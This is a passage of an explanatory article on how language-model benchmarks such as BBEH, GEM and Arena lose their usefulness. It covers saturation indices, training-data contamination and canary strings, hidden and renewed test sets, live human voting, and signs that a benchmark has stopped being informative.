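This procedure may bias the benchmark against the reference models. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 candidate questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the designers keep only the 30 questions the first model missed, the first model scores zero, while the second gets about 21 right. Making whole tasks harder has a milder effect than picking single questions, but it could still make a rival look better than an equally able reference model. The procedure also selects for anything that makes models fail, whether that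 is a need for deeper reasoning or just a longer input with more chances for error.

In the first results, from early 2025, the best general-purpose model had a harmonic mean of only 9.8%, against o3-mini's 44.8%. The ordinary averages were 23.9% and 54.2%. Scores have risen a lot since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from July, gives these ordinary averages:

| Model | Parameters | BBEH score |
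|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 74.4% |

The 12-billion-parameter model nearly matches o3-mini, and the largest beats o3-mini by 20 points. In May 2026, 74.4% was also the highest BBEH score on LLM Stats, another tracking site, but the site listed only nine models for BBEH, all with scores reported by their own developers. It listed 214 for GPQA, the set of expert-level science questions. Gemma 4 31B is a fairly small open model, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher. BBEH may therefore already be close to saturation, even though no published result shows it.

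BBEH is too hard to compare small models well. *ReSyn* (2026), which trains models on automatically generated reasoning problems, found that a model with about 7 billion parameters did worse than a program that always gives each task's most common answer. Extra training raised the model's score by about 27% in relative terms, but only to 14.29%.

Similar low scores can also hide large differences between models. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 20.3% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 19.1%, but the scoring software could not find an answer in 58.3% of GPT-OSS's outputs, compared with 4.3% of Llama's. GPT-OSS may often have reached the length limit before answering, since its typical output was nine times as long as Llama's. Among the outputs where the software found an answer, GPT-OSS got about 46% right and Llama about 21%. Part of that gap may be because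 GPT-OSS finished mainly the easier questions.

### How to measure saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a saturation index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores. If those scores are s₁ and s₅, as fractions, and the test has n questions, then:

- Uncertainty: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
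- Relative gap: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- Saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap between scores. On a test with 10,000 questions, scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.82, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. Scores of 90% and 80% give 0.02, which they class as low.

Of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual calculation of uncertainty divides by n, but they divide by the square root of n so that very large tests don't dominate the results. With the usual calculation, the two-point gap in the example would be far too large to attribute to chance, and the index would fall almost to zero. When the researchers recalculated the index the usual way, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands.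 The order of the benchmarks changed little, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring one saturated.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula makes the same gap count for more when the test is larger. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than those with fixed options.

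Akhtar and colleagues list BBH as unsaturated, whereas Kazemi and colleagues replaced it because it was saturated. They disagree partly because they define saturation differently. Kazemi and colleagues looked at how close the best scores were to 100%, while Akhtar and colleagues used an index based on how far apart the top five scores are. Old data could also explain some of the disagreement. If developers stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, the leaderboard keeps showing the gaps between older models. A model from 2024 still leads Codesota's BBH table, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards omit new models. They left the full BIG-bench out of their analysis because it lacked current results, so they have no data to support their suggestion that its breadth protects it from saturation.

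### When test questions enter the training data

Scores can also rise because a model was trained on the test data. BIG-bench's files are public, so the organisers put a marker string in them, often called a canary. The string is a warning that benchmark data should never appear in training text, followed by a long random identifier. Developers can search their training data for the identifier and delete every document that contains it. Others can give a finished model the beginning of the identifier, and if it completes the rest correctly, it has almost certainly trained on a document that included it.

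The marker works only if developers look for it and it stays with the questions. It can be lost when someone copies a task into a spreadsheet, translates it, or quotes ten questions in a blog post, or when software cuts a long file into pieces. Testing whether a model can complete the marker string isn't conclusive either, because the model may have learned the string from a web page about the marker, or may have seen hundreds of questions without it.

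OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data, so it left the benchmark out of the published results. Few outsiders could have discovered this, since OpenAI does not publish its training data.

Later evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found scores increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on material from the software projects used in the test. OpenAI also found that some automatic checks rejected correct solutions. Contamination can therefore raise scores while faulty checks lower them, and neither effect can be seen from the total score.

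Dates can rule out some contamination. Google DeepMind's pretraining data for Gemma 4 ends in January 2025, a month before Kazemi and colleagues released BBEH, so the model almost certainly did not learn BBEH's new questions at that stage. Later stages of training may have used newer material. Google DeepMind also says it filtered benchmark data out of the pretraining text, but readers cannot check how well that worked.

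### GEM's replaceable parts

GEM's organisers wanted to avoid replacing the whole benchmark each time models improved. In the first version, they managed all the data centrally, which made adding a dataset complicated. A single program calculated every metric, but the metrics often needed conflicting software, and teams with little computing power struggled to run the program.

Gehrmann and colleagues built GEMv2 from separate datasets and metrics. Each dataset has its own Hugging Face repository and follows a common format, in which every example has an input written out as text, a list of references, and an identifier. A new metric can run in an isolated software environment so that it doesn't interfere with the others. A team that has set up its system for one GEM dataset can therefore try another dataset or metric without rewriting its code.

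To enter a system online, a team uploads its outputs to the GEM website. The website stores them in a new repository and starts a job that fetches the references and calculates the metrics. The results then appear in GEM's interactive charts. The organisers designed the site to keep every submission available to other researchers. This is the most valuable part of the design, because someone who invents a better metric in 2026 can apply it to outputs from 2022, which they couldn't do with only a published table of BLEU scores.

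The test inputs, however, stay the same. Because teams can also score their outputs on their own computers, the references have to be available to everyone, including people who collect training data. The system also needs upkeep. Contributors wrote the data cards and loading code during a month-long hackathon, after which the organisers took over maintenance, and scoring relies on Hugging Face services that GEM does not control.

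Since 2022, GEM's best-documented activity has been its workshops and its 2024 shared task. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, gives the number of papers in each year's proceedings on its page for the *Workshop on Natural Language Generation, Evaluation, and Metrics (GEM)*:

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 |
| 2022 | 46 |
| 2023 | 33 |
| 2025 | 68 |
| 2026 | 77 |

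The subject has broadened as well. The last two volumes drop "Natural Language" from the title, and the 2026 call for papers, ACL's *The Fifth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop*, is about evaluating language models in general. It cites Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, as its example of a living benchmark, rather than GEM's own collection.

The number of workshop papers can grow without more teams submitting outputs to the benchmark, and a better evaluation method may be published but never added to GEM's software. The 2024 task had new inputs, but its human ratings took about 18 months to appear, and models improve a great deal in that time.

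### Hidden tests, new tests and live voting

One way to prevent contamination is to keep the test hidden, as Liu and colleagues did with GLGE's answers. Hiding the answers makes them much harder to memorise, but models can still get better at the task. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the 60 they studied were private.

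ARC Prize has had to keep writing harder versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests with partly hidden questions. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model, at the same reasoning setting, scored 97.5% on the first version, 88.3% on the second and 30.2% on the third. Hidden tests also require users to trust whoever runs them, since nobody else can check the questions for errors.

If a test is renewed regularly, its old questions can be made public without exposing the next set, which has not been written yet. The mathematics exam AIME, for example, gets new questions every year. Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2% on the 2026 exam, whose questions were written after the model's pretraining data ended. But each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so if a model has an 89% chance of getting each one right, its score on a single run will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. A new set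 may also be easier or harder than the last, so comparing years requires running some of the same models on both. For generation tasks, new inputs often require new references or human ratings, which cost more.

Live human voting comes closest to everyday writing. On Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, a person sends a request to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If model A is rated d points above model B, its expected share of the votes between them is:

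Expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Users keep submitting new requests, and no model can reach a maximum score. But voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, and the requests reflect the interests of the site's users.

Voting can also become less able to separate models. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had ratings between 1,503 and 1,481. With a gap of 22 points, the first would win about 53% of votes against the fourth. In Google DeepMind's copy of the June rankings, GLM 5.1 is 15th and GLM 5.2 is 25th, but their ratings differ by only 4 points, with margins of error of 6 and 10. The ten-place difference is therefore little evidence that GLM 5.1 is better.

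Live voting is the most relevant of the three for choosing a system to write text if the job resembles ordinary chat. New inputs each year would be more useful for a narrow job, such as describing restaurants, because the organiser can check every output for missing or invented facts. Hidden tests suit tasks that have definite answers and take a lot of work to write.

### Signs that a benchmark has stopped being informative

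A benchmark can reliably rank the leading models only if the gaps between their scores are larger than the uncertainty in those scores. If five models score between 91% and 93% on 500 questions, a different set of questions could easily put them in another order. A wide gap is weaker evidence that the benchmark is still useful if the newest leaderboard entry is two years old, because current models missing from the leaderboard may score too close together to rank.

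A model that answers every question correctly may still score below 100%, because some of the official answers may be wrong. If 5% are wrong, it will score about 95%, and a model that scores 98% has probably learned some of the mistakes. To find these errors, readers can look for published corrections or examine the questions that all the best models get "wrong".

Low scores can be just as uninformative. When all models score near chance, the benchmark may be too hard for them, or the scoring software may be failing to find their answers. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant when the top models' scores are indistinguishable but not near the maximum. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

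Saturation is harder to see on generation benchmarks because nobody knows what score perfect text would get. GLGE's best average was 36.5, but even a faultless writer would score below 100, since good text can differ from the reference. A tester can estimate the limit by having another person do the task and scoring their text as if a system had written it. Once models score as high as that person, further gains probably mean they are imitating the references better.

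A sharp fall in scores on new questions is the clearest sign of contamination. A tester can write 100 questions in the style of the originals and run the same models on both sets. If a model drops from 92% to 75% while people find the two sets equally hard, its original score is a poor guide to how it will handle new work. If the scores stay about the same and the leading models still tie, they have probably learned the task. The benchmark can then serve as a minimum standard for new models, while researchers use other tests to compare the best ones.
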